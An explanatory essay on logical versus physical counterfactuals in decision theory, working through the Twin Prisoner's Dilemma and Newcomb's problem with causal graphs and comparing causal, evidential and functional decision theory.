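# Logical and Physical Counterfactuals: Evaluating an Action When Another Agent Shares Your Code

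## Background: copies, causal graphs and two kinds of "what if"

Logical and physical counterfactuals are two ways of answering the question "what would happen if this agent acted differently?" They give the same answer for most decisions, but they can differ when something else runs the agent's decision procedure, because the two actions are then correlated although neither causes the other. Philosophers have argued about such cases since the late 1960s, mostly using human twins and very accurate predictors as examples. Computer programs make such cases easier to state exactly.

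Two copies of one program run on separate machines with no connection between them. Each copy receives the same input, a description of the game it is in, and outputs either "cooperate" or "defect". The program is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. The copies play the game once, and each copy's goal is a high payoff for itself. The table gives the payoffs to "this copy"; the other copy's payoffs are symmetric.

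| | Other copy cooperates | Other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| This copy cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| This copy defects | 3 | 1 |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other player does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. It becomes a Twin Prisoner's Dilemma when the two players run the same decision procedure on the same input. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses the same numbers for a game between two identical deterministic agents, each of whom knows that the other is identical.

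There is a plainer way to describe the same payoffs. Each player starts with 1, and cooperating means paying 1 to give the other player 2. If both cooperate, each has 1 − 1 + 2 = 2. If neither does, each keeps the 1. A lone defector keeps the 1 and receives 2, which makes 3, and a lone cooperator pays the 1 away and gets nothing back. In one line:

own payoff = 1 − (1 if I cooperate) + (2 if the other cooperates)

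In this Prisoner's Dilemma, though not in all of them, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 whatever the other copy does, and a player gains only from the other's cooperation. So a copy has a self-interested reason to cooperate only if its own cooperating bears in some way on whether the other copy cooperates.

### Expected utility

Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome; here it is the payoff. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. Those probabilities may depend on the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who doesn't study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. He has forgotten that studying makes passing more likely. When he calculates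 the expected utility of studying, he has to weight passing by its probability *if he studies*.

For the two copies this gives:

expected utility of cooperating = 2 × P(other cooperates if I cooperate)

expected utility of defecting = 1 + 2 × P(other cooperates if I defect)

People agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what "if" means, and two readings of it give opposite answers for the same two machines. On the first reading, the probability that the other copy cooperates is the same, p, in both lines. Cooperating then scores 2p and defecting scores 2p + 1, so defecting wins by the 1 it saves. On the second reading, that probability is 1 in the upper line and 0 in the lower, because the copies always match. Cooperating then scores 2 and defecting scores 1.

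### Causal graphs, conditioning and intervention

The usual tool for separating these readings is the causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. *Causal Models* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Cheryl, who sometimes has a potassium deficiency that she cannot detect. The deficiency tends to make her eat a banana and also tends to give her a migraine, but bananas don't cause migraines. The graph therefore has one arrow from the deficiency to the banana, another from the deficiency to the migraine, and none between the banana and the migraine.

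Cheryl has the deficiency on 20 days out of 100. She eats a banana on 90% of the days with the deficiency and 10% of the days without it, and she gets migraines at the same two rates. She therefore eats a banana on 26 days, 18 of them with the deficiency, and gets a migraine on about 17 of the 26. The probability of a migraine is about 65% given that she has eaten a banana and about 12% given that she hasn't. These figures come from conditioning, which means updating beliefs on learning a variable's value while leaving every arrow in the graph in place. Learning that she ate a banana makes a migraine more probable because the banana is evidence of the deficiency, which causes migraines.

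An intervention is a different operation, which *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013) defines on the equations behind the graph, one for each variable. Intervening on X, written do(X = x), replaces the equation that normally determines X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the graph, this removes every arrow into X. The paper's example is a garden sprinkler that runs mostly in dry seasons. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry, but someone who turns it on learns nothing about the season.

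If we treat Cheryl's eating the banana as an intervention, we remove the arrow from the deficiency to the banana, and the chance of a migraine is 26% whether she eats it or not. If the banana has a utility of 1 and a migraine has a utility of −20, conditioning gives eating a score of about −12 and abstaining about −2.4, so abstaining looks far better. Under intervention, eating scores −4.2 and abstaining −5.2, so eating is better by exactly 1, the value of the banana.

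The two programs have a graph of the same shape, with their common source code at the top, an arrow from it to each machine's output, and no arrow between the outputs. A shared-origin link is a connection like this one, which runs through common code, training or ancestry rather than from one process to the other. An observer who sees one machine output "cooperate" can be sure that the other does too, but forcing one machine's output to "cooperate" does not change the other's.

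### Three decision theories and two suppositions

Three theories of rational choice recur in the literature on these cases. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the action whose causal effects are best in expectation. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it chooses the action it would most like to learn it had taken. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a rival to both, functional decision theory (FDT), in *Functional Decision Theory*. Under FDT, an agent chooses the output it would want its decision procedure to have wherever that procedure is run.

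If both copies in fact defect, CDT and FDT differ on what would have happened had this copy cooperated. CDT uses a physical counterfactual, which changes this machine's action and holds fixed everything that the action does not cause. The other machine is in another room and still defects, so this copy gets 0 and the other gets 3. FDT uses a logical counterfactual, which supposes that the computation itself returns "cooperate" on this input. Both machines run that program, so both cooperate and each copy gets 2.

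Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the logical case with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. If a cosmic ray corrupted one calculator's display, the other would still show 7336. But anyone who supposes that the sum itself equals some other number must also suppose that both calculators show that number.

Both suppositions are somewhat problematic. The sum can only be 7336, and a deterministic program cannot return "cooperate" on an input for which it returns "defect". The physical version has a similar problem, since a machine that starts in the same state and obeys the same laws will produce the same output. Still, a deterministic agent can weigh its options only if the question "what if I did the other thing?" means something.

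EDT needs neither kind of counterfactual. An evidential reasoner conditions on the proposition "I cooperate" and considers what else is then likely to be true. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, this leads to the same two outcomes as the logical counterfactual, mutual cooperation or mutual defection. The difference in method matters in the case of Cheryl's bananas. Conditioning on her eating a banana makes a migraine more likely, but a logical counterfactual has no obvious link to the migraine, because nothing in the story suggests that the potassium deficiency runs a copy of her reasoning.

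### Newcomb's problem

Much of the argument about copies began with a different puzzle. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing, and left it empty otherwise. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, she has been right 99% of the time. She has now left, and the agent knows all this. Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, but one-boxers nearly always leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand.

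In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, the philosopher David Lewis traced part of the disagreement over the puzzle to grammar. He wrote that one-boxers find indicative conditionals convincing: if I take one box I will be a millionaire, and if I take both I will not. Two-boxers such as Lewis hold that the million is either already there or it isn't, and that the agent has no choice about that.

### How the question developed

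Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophers in a 1969 paper, crediting it to the physicist William Newcomb. The paper also contains a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins. Nozick was interested in a conflict between two principles. The first is that an agent should take an option that does better in every state of the world. The second is that it should maximise expected utility, which at the time was calculated with conditional probabilities.

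According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker suggested a way to reconcile the two principles in a 1972 letter to Lewis. He proposed replacing the probability of a state *given* an act with the probability of a subjunctive conditional of the form "if I were to do this, that would be so." Since the act does not affect the prediction, the conditional "if I were to take one box, the predictor would have foreseen one-boxing" is as probable as the prediction. Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a developed version of the idea in 1978 and used it to distinguish causal from evidential decision theory.

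A year later, Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two puzzles are the same. In his version of the dilemma, which uses Newcomb's payoffs, each prisoner may take a thousand dollars or leave it, and receives a million if the *other* prisoner leaves his thousand. Each prisoner can therefore be sure of a thousand, but nothing he does can affect whether he gets the million. Newcomb's agent is in the same position, except that the million depends on a prediction.

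Lewis then relaxed the conditions on the prediction. It need not come before the choice, and nobody need actually make it. The million only has to depend on some process whose outcome could justify a prediction. The best such process is simulation, which means building a replica of the agent, putting it in a replica of the predicament, and watching what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of bits in a computer. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, namely the other prisoner. The resemblance does not have to be close, because with a thousand at stake against a million, the causal and evidential calculations disagree once the agent's average estimate of the replica's reliability passes 50.05%.

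The standard payoffs have the same form but use smaller amounts. Each copy can keep 1 or give it up, and it receives 2 if the other copy gives up its 1. Lewis thought it rational to keep the money in both puzzles, however alike the two players might be.

Douglas Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, reached the opposite conclusion using an analogy with arithmetic. Two schoolchildren in distant counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. Hofstadter argued that if reasoning alone settles what to do in a symmetric game, it settles it the same way for every player, so each should ask which shared answer would be best. He called players superrational if they reason like this and rely on one another to do so. He answered the worry that this amounts to magic by imagining a pile of sealed envelopes containing other people's answers to the division. A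 pupil who notices her own mistake and changes 49 to 39 revises her belief about what the envelopes contained all along, without thinking that their contents have changed.

In 1983 Hofstadter tried the idea on twenty friends, each of whom submitted a single move to play against the other nineteen. Each player would have earned $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected. Hofstadter expected a majority to cooperate, but fourteen defected and only six cooperated, some of them for reasons he thought were wrong. The result is evidence about what bright people do when asked to reason alone, but it leaves open what copies should do, because his friends clearly did not share a decision procedure. Hofstadter later wished his letter had stressed how rational all the players were.

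Leslie (1991) imagined an exact double in another half of the universe, whose acts match one's own. To kill a bird there, one need only throw a stone in the right way here. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and granted that it is not true causation, but insisted that it guarantees results just as well.

Later work on agents with source code took up the idea that a model of the world can include an agent's decision procedure. Timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, adds a node to the causal graph for a logical fact, the output of the agent's algorithm. The Alignment Forum article *Newcomb's Problem* explains that this node affects both the agent's decision and the predictor's forecast of it. The LessWrong discussion *Hofstadter's Superrationality* finds the core of the theory in Hofstadter's earlier remark that his letter demanded reasoning and did not really allow choice.

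Soares and Fallenstein, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, approached the problem through the design of artificial agents, whose code others may hold, copy or study. In one of their examples, which involves no duplicate, an agent faces a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who know its inner workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate.

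## Comparing the payoff table with the physical set-up

The payoff table gives the result of each pair of moves. It doesn't show who wrote the program, how it came to be on two machines or why either machine moves as it does. To choose a move from the table, a copy also has to assume something about what the other copy will do. The usual assumption treats the other copy's move as a state of the world that the choosing copy cannot affect.

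### The argument for defecting

Let q be the probability that the other copy cooperates. The expected utility is then 2q for cooperating and 1 + 2q for defecting, so defecting is better by 1 for every value of q. The argument therefore works even for a player who knows nothing about its opponent. Game theorists say that defecting dominates cooperating.

Defecting's advantage of 1 depends on q being the same number in both formulas. If the other copy cooperates with probability q₁ when this copy cooperates and q₂ when this copy defects, the advantage is guaranteed to be 1 only if q₁ and q₂ are equal. For exact copies, q₁ is 1 and q₂ is 0, so cooperating has the higher payoff. Two copies of a deterministic program can reach only two of the table's four cells, those in which they make the same move, so neither can get the payoff of 3 for defecting against a cooperator.

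Decision theorists have a rule that the states in a decision table should be independent of the acts. The student who thinks studying is wasted effort breaks this rule by treating "will pass" as a state, although studying helps to bring it about. But Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains that "independent" could mean probabilistically or causally independent, and that this choice distinguishes EDT from CDT. The other copy's move is causally independent of this copy's move but probabilistically dependent on it, so the table with a single q is proper by CDT's standard and faulty by EDT's. A causal decision theorist can agree that the conditional probabilities q₁ and q₂ are 1 and 0, and still hold that the choice should be based on the unconditional q.

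### Why the moves match

The table with a single q is an abstract state-action model that treats the state as unaffected by the action and independent of it. A physically realistic model begins earlier, when somebody wrote a program and installed it on two machines. The code is therefore a cause of both moves, and the agent is itself a product of these events.

The two models make different predictions. Suppose a technician has one program that cooperates on this input and another that defects. She loads the cooperating program onto both machines in 50 pairs and the defecting program onto both machines in another 50. Half of the machines cooperate, so q is 1/2. If the two moves in a pair were independent, she could expect about 25 pairs in which both cooperate, 25 in which both defect and 50 in which the moves differ. Instead, she will find 50 pairs in which both cooperate, 50 in which both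 defect and none in which the moves differ.

She could easily miss the error, because the abstract model gives the right overall rate of cooperation and the right average payoff, which is 1.5 in both models. The error shows up when she compares cooperators with defectors. With q at 1/2, the model predicts that cooperators will average 1 and defectors 2, but in these pairs every cooperator gets 2 and every defector gets 1.

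The example needs two programs because a correlation requires variation. If every machine ran the cooperating program, they would all cooperate, and the technician would have no data on how one machine's move varies with the other's. With a single pair of machines, the variation is in the beliefs of someone who does not yet know what the program will output, such as a copy that is still deliberating.

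*Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (Spohn 2003) sets out the causal Markov condition, which lets us infer a missing cause from a correlation. Under this condition, once we know a variable's direct causes in a correct causal graph, only its effects can give us more information about it. If a graph has no arrows into either of two moves, the condition implies that the moves are independent. If they are in fact correlated, the graph is wrong, and either one move affects the other or something affects both (Reichenbach's principle of the common cause). The machines are not connected, so neither output affects the other, and the graph must be missing a common cause.

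This inference has limits. A handful of matches may be luck. Selection can also produce a correlation. If someone collected pairs of unrelated programs and discarded every pair whose outputs differed, the remaining pairs would match perfectly. As Spohn notes, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright also rejects the part of the condition that requires a common cause to explain the whole correlation between its effects. Her objection matters little here, because the program and the input together determine each output, so no correlation remains once both are fixed.

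### Agents outside and inside the world

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe the same contrast as one between "dualistic" and "physicalistic" models. In a dualistic model, the agent influences its environment only through its actions, and the environment holds no other information about the agent. Everitt et al. think this assumption is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, which explains why it is so common in AI research. The assumption fails when other agents run the same source code, because each agent then meets "'echoes' of its own decision making".

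Their physicalistic model of a single decision has three variables. A hidden state s, which the agent can't observe, influences both the agent's action a and the percept e that it receives afterwards. The joint probability is

P(s, a, e) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a)

Only the middle factor, P(a | s), has no place in the payoff table. It is the probability of the agent's own action under each hidden state. For the technician's machines, s is the program on a given pair, and P(a | s) is 1 for the move that program makes. The percept can be the other machine's move, which the agent learns once the game is over.

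Leonard Savage's classical decision theory assumes a probability distribution over outcomes for each action. Everitt and colleagues point out that the physicalistic model supplies a joint distribution instead. A modeller can derive either P(e | a) from it by conditioning or P(e | do(a)) by intervening, and the classical theory gives no guidance on which to use.

Much of this literature uses AIXI as its example of a dualistic agent. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner, which considers every computable environment and plans for the best expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it believes that it interacts with its environment from outside and that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. They study a variant that treats its actions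 as explainable by the same rules as its percepts.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) connects the problem to the agent being smaller than the world it is in. A world sufficiently larger than the agent may contain other copies of it. An online version published by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) notes that decision theory usually looks for the action a that maximises some function f(a), which assumes that we can separate agent and world well enough to see outcomes as a function of the action. It describes two robots with the same code and the same experiences. Each robot might take itself to control both robots or only itself, depending on where it draws the boundary around "yourself". The payoff table becomes a function of one copy's action only after someone draws that boundary to include one copy and exclude the other.

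### Drawing a box around one copy

In *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that this boundary is in the wrong place. He counts an abstraction, or simplified description, as valid when the low-level details of its different components are independent given the high-level variables. For example, astronomers can treat distant stars as point masses because the churning of plasma inside one star is roughly independent of the churning inside another, given each star's total mass, momentum and position.

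Describing a running program as an "agent" is an abstraction of this kind. It discards the loops, function calls and data structures, and keeps only the statement that the output maximises some objective on the given input. If we draw a box around one of two copies and describe it this way, the details we discard are the same as those inside the other copy. They are not independent given the high-level description, so the abstraction "leaks". A box around both copies and their source code has no such leak, because it contains all the shared details. Wentworth hopes to derive from this a conclusion much like FDT's, that each copy should act as if it were choosing for both, without starting from a claim about what agents should do.

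Wentworth also says the argument has "huge glaring holes". The internal details of the copies' calculations affect the payoffs only through their outputs, so it is unclear why the agent should care whether those details are correlated. He suggests that an agent who doesn't yet know its own output can treat shared details as evidence that the outputs will match, but he calls this reply hand-wavy and says he isn't satisfied with it.

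His other worry is convergent evolution. Two programs with unrelated histories might compute the same function by different means. Their outputs would match, but their low-level structures would not be correlated, so the abstraction would not leak. He defers to Demski, who has argued that decision theory should deal with agents whose behaviour matches for a reason, and not necessarily with agents that happen to have the same code. In the discussion below the post, Wentworth adds that identical details are harmless when accidental, as when two dice show the same number, and that only a systematic correlation breaks the abstraction. But convergence may not be accidental in this sense. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) lists it alongside a shared creation process as a way similarities between agents naturally arise, since similar tasks tend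 to produce similar strategies.

Wentworth's leak resembles the technician's discovery because in both cases two parts of a model vary together when the model implies that they shouldn't. This correlation is good evidence that we will get some questions wrong if we describe only one copy, including any question about how the two copies behave together. Wentworth's first worry shows that the argument is incomplete, because describing only one copy may or may not mislead us about which move that copy should make. We can't tell until we decide what makes a move good.

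### Leaving the code out properly

A modeller may have good reasons to leave the code out of the graph. Spohn works out what such a graph must look like to keep the probabilities of the remaining variables correct.

When we delete a variable C, we keep all the arrows that didn't involve it and add some new ones. If A affected B through C, we draw an arrow from A to B. If C was a common cause of A and B, we draw an arrow from the earlier to the later. We also draw an arrow from A to B if A and C both affected another variable D, C also affected B, and B comes last. In that case, anyone who knows D can learn something about C from A, and so something about B.

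In the sprinkler example, the season affects both the rain and the sprinkler. If we delete the season from the graph, an arrow appears between rain and sprinkler, although neither influences the other. An arrow in a small graph may therefore stand for a direct influence, an indirect one or a common cause that the graph omits. Spohn recommends regarding any causal graph we draw as the reduction of a larger one that we don't yet know.

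For the two copies, deleting the code leaves an arrow from one move to the other. The payoff table with a single q has no such arrow, so it isn't a simplified version of the physical set-up. As a prediction, it fits two unrelated programs playing each other.

Spohn applies this result to a Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, for which he proposes a new kind of solution, the "dependency equilibrium". In a dependency equilibrium, the players' moves may be correlated, and each player makes only moves that have the highest expected utility conditional on making them. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, but mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Spohn dismissed the idea when he first thought of it in 1982, because it seemed to require each player's action to cause the other's. He later came to think that this apparent loop may be what remains after a common cause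 is deleted from the graph.

The leftover arrow makes CDT's recommendation depend on which copy moves first. If this copy moves one second before its twin, the reduced graph has an arrow from this copy's move to the twin's. Intervening on this copy's move leaves that arrow in place, so CDT compares 2 with 1 and recommends cooperating. If this copy moves one second after its twin, the arrow runs into this copy's move, the intervention removes the arrow, and CDT recommends defecting. But a one-second difference between two unconnected machines surely can't matter to what either should do. Spohn sees the same difficulty where the deleted common cause is the agent's own decision. He stipulates that the leftover arrows always run from the action to the decision's other effects, whatever the order in time. This makes cooperation rational in his account, but the stipulation rests on a view about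 intervening on the decision that produces the action, rather than on the action itself.

Everitt and colleagues found a counterpart to this in their own model. Averaging over the hidden states of any model gives a new model with only one hidden state and the same probabilities for every sequence of actions and percepts. EDT uses only those probabilities, so its choices stay the same. CDT's choices change in every problem where it disagreed with EDT, because there is no longer any uncertainty about the hidden state for the intervention to disconnect from the action. For the technician's machines, the averaged model gives the other machine a probability of 1 of cooperating if this one does and 0 if it doesn't, so CDT recommends cooperating. The modeller has to decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state, and Everitt and colleagues leave finding a general principle for this as an open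 question.

CDT can recommend different actions in two models that agree on everything observable, which looks bad for the theory. A causal decision theorist can reasonably reply that CDT evaluates an action by what it would cause, so it should use the graph that represents the causes correctly. That graph includes the shared code. A model that omits this common cause contains an arrow for an influence that does not exist.

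### Putting the code back

In the full graph the hidden state is the program, and each of the two programs has a probability of 1/2. EDT and CDT now calculate the probability of the other machine's move as follows:

EDT: P(e | a) = sum over s of P(e | s, a) × P(s | a)

CDT: P(e | do(a)) = sum over s of P(e | s, a) × P(s)

The only difference is in the last factor. Under EDT, if we suppose that this machine cooperates, the pair must have the cooperating program, so P(s | a) is 1 for that program. The other machine then cooperates too, so cooperating scores 2, while defecting scores 1. Under CDT, the intervention removes the arrow from the program to this machine's move, so each program keeps its probability of 1/2. Cooperating scores 2 × 1/2 = 1 and defecting scores 1 + 2 × 1/2 = 2. These are the original formulas, 2q and 1 + 2q, with q = 1/2. Defecting still scores 1 more than cooperating,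 even though the modeller has restored the common cause and the graph now correctly predicts that every pair will match.

A modeller can therefore end up with a single q in two ways. They may have forgotten that the two machines run the same code, which is a factual mistake the technician can expose by looking at how pairs of machines behave. Or they may know about the shared code and cut the arrow on purpose, because CDT evaluates an action as an intervention. Spohn describes this as the standard approach in decision theory. The agent's own actions have no causes in the model and the agent assigns them no probabilities, so whatever its actions do not affect is also probabilistically independent of them. On that view, game theorists who treat the players' moves as independent are not overlooking anything. Spohn defended two-boxing on these grounds for more than twenty years before he changed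 his mind.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves a gap in the case of exact copies. When an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own source code, its opponent defects if and only if it does, but their formalism does not represent this connection because it is logical rather than causal. The calculation above avoided this problem by making the agent unsure which program it was running. If the agent has instead read the code but not yet worked out its output, the hidden state has only one possible value, and neither conditioning nor intervening can change its probability. In a graph where the code is the only link between the moves, even EDT would then treat the other copy's move as independent of the agent's, although the two outputs must match. The agent is still uncertain about the result of a computation, which is not a variable in a graph of physical causes.

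Meulemans and colleagues include the agent in the model from the start. Their agents hold beliefs about whole "universes", each containing the agent's own behaviour and its surroundings, and they predict their own actions as well as their percepts. An agent's action can therefore be evidence about which universe it is in, and so about how similar agents will act. Meulemans and colleagues consider both of the familiar ways to choose an action with such a model, and the model contains the information about other agents in either case. The agent can condition on its action and update its beliefs about the universe accordingly, or it can apply do() to the action and update those beliefs only on what it perceives.

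They choose conditioning for two reasons. It allows forms of cooperation that CDT rules out, and it fits current foundation models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow for interventions. The first reason will not persuade anyone who thinks that a copy should defect, and the second is about what is practical to build. Neither shows that an agent using do() has made an error. Such an agent could predict with certainty that its twin will make the same move, bet on it at any odds, and still defect.

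## Choosing which variable the imagined change alters

In a graph that includes the shared code, we could represent "if I cooperated" by changing the signal that leaves this machine, the program inside it, or the result of the calculation that both machines carry out. This machine cooperates in every case, but whether the other machine also cooperates depends on which variable we change.

### Four options

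Anna Salamon (2009), in the LessWrong post *Decision theory*, works through these possibilities using interventions on a causal graph. Before intervening, one has to translate a phrase such as "if I cooperated" into a list of nodes to set, a step Salamon acknowledges skipping. She finds at least three plausible ways to do this for an agent's own choices.

The most obvious node to set is the agent's action, which gives CDT. Another is the agent's "innards", meaning the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions. An agent that sets this node asks which circuitry would have the best effects, including effects on anyone who examines it, and then acts as that circuitry would. The last is the output of an abstract computation that the agent carries out. A similar agent elsewhere, or a predictor working out what the agent will do, may carry out the same computation, and setting its output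 changes what all of them do. Timeless decision theory and its successor, FDT, set this node.

A fourth option is to condition on the action, as EDT does, which sets nothing.

Salamon explained to a reader that an agent setting a node must treat that node as uncorrelated with everything except its effects. By choosing a node, a modeller also chooses which correlations the agent will take into account.

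For the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, let q again be the probability that this copy, before supposing anything about its own move, assigns to the other copy cooperating. The copy is still deliberating, so q is between 0 and 1. With the standard payoffs, the four options give the following results.

| What "if I cooperate" or "if I defect" does | Chance the other cooperates if I cooperate | Chance the other cooperates if I defect | Expected utility of cooperating | Expected utility of defecting | Verdict |
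|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets this machine's action | q | q | 2q | 1 + 2q | Defect |
| Sets this machine's innards | q | q | 2q | 1 + 2q | Defect |
| Sets the computation's output | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Conditions on this machine's action | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |

The verdict for the innards assumes that a technician installed both machines from a master disk, so this machine's circuitry has no effect on the other's. Salamon points out that an agent of this kind cooperates only if having cooperative innards would physically cause the other player to cooperate.

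The technician could instead have installed the program on machine A and then copied A's disk onto machine B. If the innards node stands for what was on the disk before she copied it, a copy that knows it is on A now compares 2 with 1 and cooperates, because different contents on A's disk would have meant different contents on B's. A copy that knows it is on B still defects. A copy that thinks it equally likely to be on either machine expects an average of 1 + q from each move, so it has no reason to prefer one. It is hard to see why the order in which someone filled two identical disks should matter this much. A defender of the innards option can reply that A's disk really did influence B's, whereas a master disk influences both.

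### What belongs under the computation

For the twins, setting the computation's output gives the same numbers as conditioning, but the two methods rest on different relations. FDT uses what Yudkowsky and Soares call "subjunctive dependence", in which two physical systems that compute the same function both depend on that function. A calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo have this dependence in the sums they display, but not in their colours. If both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would still have left the one in Tokyo pink.

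Two programs can run the same computation without a common cause. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine humans and aliens on opposite sides of the universe who have independently discovered arithmetic and built calculators. A graph of physical causes might contain no common cause for the matching answers, but both calculators run the same computation. The computation node therefore covers independently developed programs that run the same computation, as well as copies. A shared origin can produce two instances of a computation, but it can also produce similarities unrelated to the computation.

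Yudkowsky and Soares also describe the difference between CDT and FDT in terms of tokens and types. The letter "a" is one type, and the word "banana" contains three tokens of it. When a CDT agent considers cooperating, it imagines changing only what this machine does on this occasion, a single token. An FDT agent imagines changing the type, which changes every token of it.

We then need to know which things are tokens of the type. In the discussion below Salamon's post, one commenter objected to positing an abstract computation. The commenter argued that we can compare two similar plants directly, without calling both instances of an ideal plant, and that we should treat two processes the same way. This seemed especially important to the commenter because nobody may be able to find out whether two different programs always give the same output. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether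 computations exist as separate objects. They say that they posit one only to simplify the exposition, and that we could instead say that the two agents depend on each other. The commenter's practical worry remains, because although exact copies obviously belong under the same node, a modeller needs some test for programs that only resemble each other.

### Mechanised causal graphs

Salamon's three kinds of agent each have their own diagram, which makes them awkward to compare. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) expresses the options as different operations on one kind of graph.

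Newcomb's problem has three variables: the agent's decision D, the prediction P and the utility U. Both D and P affect U. They are also correlated, although neither causes the other, so an ordinary causal graph needs another node for whatever disposes the agent to take one box or two.

A mechanised graph gives each object-level variable such a node as a parent, called a mechanism variable. The object-level variables here are D, P and U, which represent what happens on a particular occasion. The value of the mechanism variable for a variable V sets the probability distribution of V given its object-level parents. The mechanism variable for a decision is the agent's decision rule, R, and the one for the prediction is the predictor's way of predicting.

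Mechanism nodes can have arrows between them. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from R to the predictor's mechanism, because the predictor based her method on what she knows about the agent. R therefore affects the agent's payoff by two routes, one through the decision and the other through the predictor's mechanism and the prediction.

In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the twin's move T replaces the prediction, and the twin has its own decision rule. MacDermott and colleagues describe both rules as compiled from the same source code. The agent knows that the code compiles to the same rule on both machines, but it can find out what the rule does only by deciding.

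A causal model has to specify two things for every variable, how to measure it and how to intervene on it. For most variables this is so obvious that nobody spells it out. For R it isn't obvious, because "change the agent's decision rule" could mean either of two interventions:

- On the physical reading, we change what the code compiled to on this machine. The source code is a common cause of the two rules, and the intervention removes the arrow from the code to R. The twin's rule stays as it was.
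- On the logical reading, we change how this source code compiles everywhere. The twin's rule comes from the same code, so it changes too. The graph has an arrow from R to the twin's rule, and MacDermott and colleagues call such a graph a "logical-causal" model.

The logical arrow runs from this agent to its twin because the graph represents this agent's point of view. In the twin's graph, the arrow would run the other way. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the graph could show mutual causation instead. Salamon places the computation above both agents, so the graph doesn't require a choice of direction.

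The logical graph also covers a case that Everitt and colleagues had left open, in which an agent has read its source code but hasn't worked out the output. The link now runs from one rule to the other, and knowing the source code doesn't block it.

### The formulas

MacDermott and colleagues can now write each theory as an instruction for calculating expected utility:

EDT: E[U | D = d]

CDT: E[U | do(D = d)]

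FDT: E[U | do(R = r)], in a logical-causal model

Here d is an action, r is a decision rule, and E[U | ...] is the expected utility after conditioning or intervening. If the agent observes something before it acts, EDT and CDT also condition on the observation.

The formulas give the scores in the table above for the twins. An EDT agent conditions on D and so learns about R, and therefore about the twin's rule. A CDT agent instead cuts the arrow from R to D. An FDT agent sets R itself, and both its own decision and the twin's rule are effects of R in the logical graph.

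The probabilities in all three formulas are the agent's own, and they may be wrong. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists often call these probabilities subjective without formally distinguishing them from objective ones. He adds a variable M to the graph to represent the agent's model of its situation, and defines EDT and CDT as maximising expected utility according to M. This helps in judging a copy's choice, because an EDT agent that mistakes its twin for a stranger will defect due to its false model, even though it applies its formula correctly.

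The formulas also differ in the evidence an agent would need to apply them. EDT needs only observations of similar agents making similar decisions, which the technician could get by watching her pairs of machines. CDT needs an experiment in which someone outside the system assigns actions at random, so that no predictor could have foreseen them. She could run one by tossing a coin to set one machine's output in each pair, and she would find that the other machine's output doesn't depend on the toss. To learn the effects of a decision rule under physical causation, she would randomly replace the compiled program on one machine.

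MacDermott and colleagues know of no experiment that would let an agent learn the probabilities FDT needs. We can often imagine what would follow if some code compiled differently everywhere, but they say nobody has formalised the idea well enough to explain how an agent could learn those probabilities, even in principle. The technician could put another program on both machines, but she would only learn what that program does.

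Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar way to avoid the contradiction. An agent might ask "what if I used a different decision function?" rather than "what if my decision function had a different output?", since running another program involves no contradiction. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem has modelled the function the agent actually uses. To keep the prediction in line with the action, the agent must imagine that everyone who predicts its real function predicts it as if it behaved like the other one, which amounts to supposing a different output. Likewise, if one of two identical copies imagines running another function, its twin still runs the original, and the twin's imagined action changes only if the copy also imagines that the original behaves differently.

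### Why choosing a policy works for Newcomb's problem but not for a twin

Changing the decision rule R instead of the action is enough to make an agent take one box in Newcomb's problem, but not necessarily enough to make it cooperate with its copy. The Newcomb result doesn't require logical causation. On the physical reading, an agent that sets R changes what the predictor examined, and so changes the prediction. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a one-boxing rule is worth an expected $990,000 and a two-boxing rule $11,000. Salamon's innards agent takes one box for the same reason.

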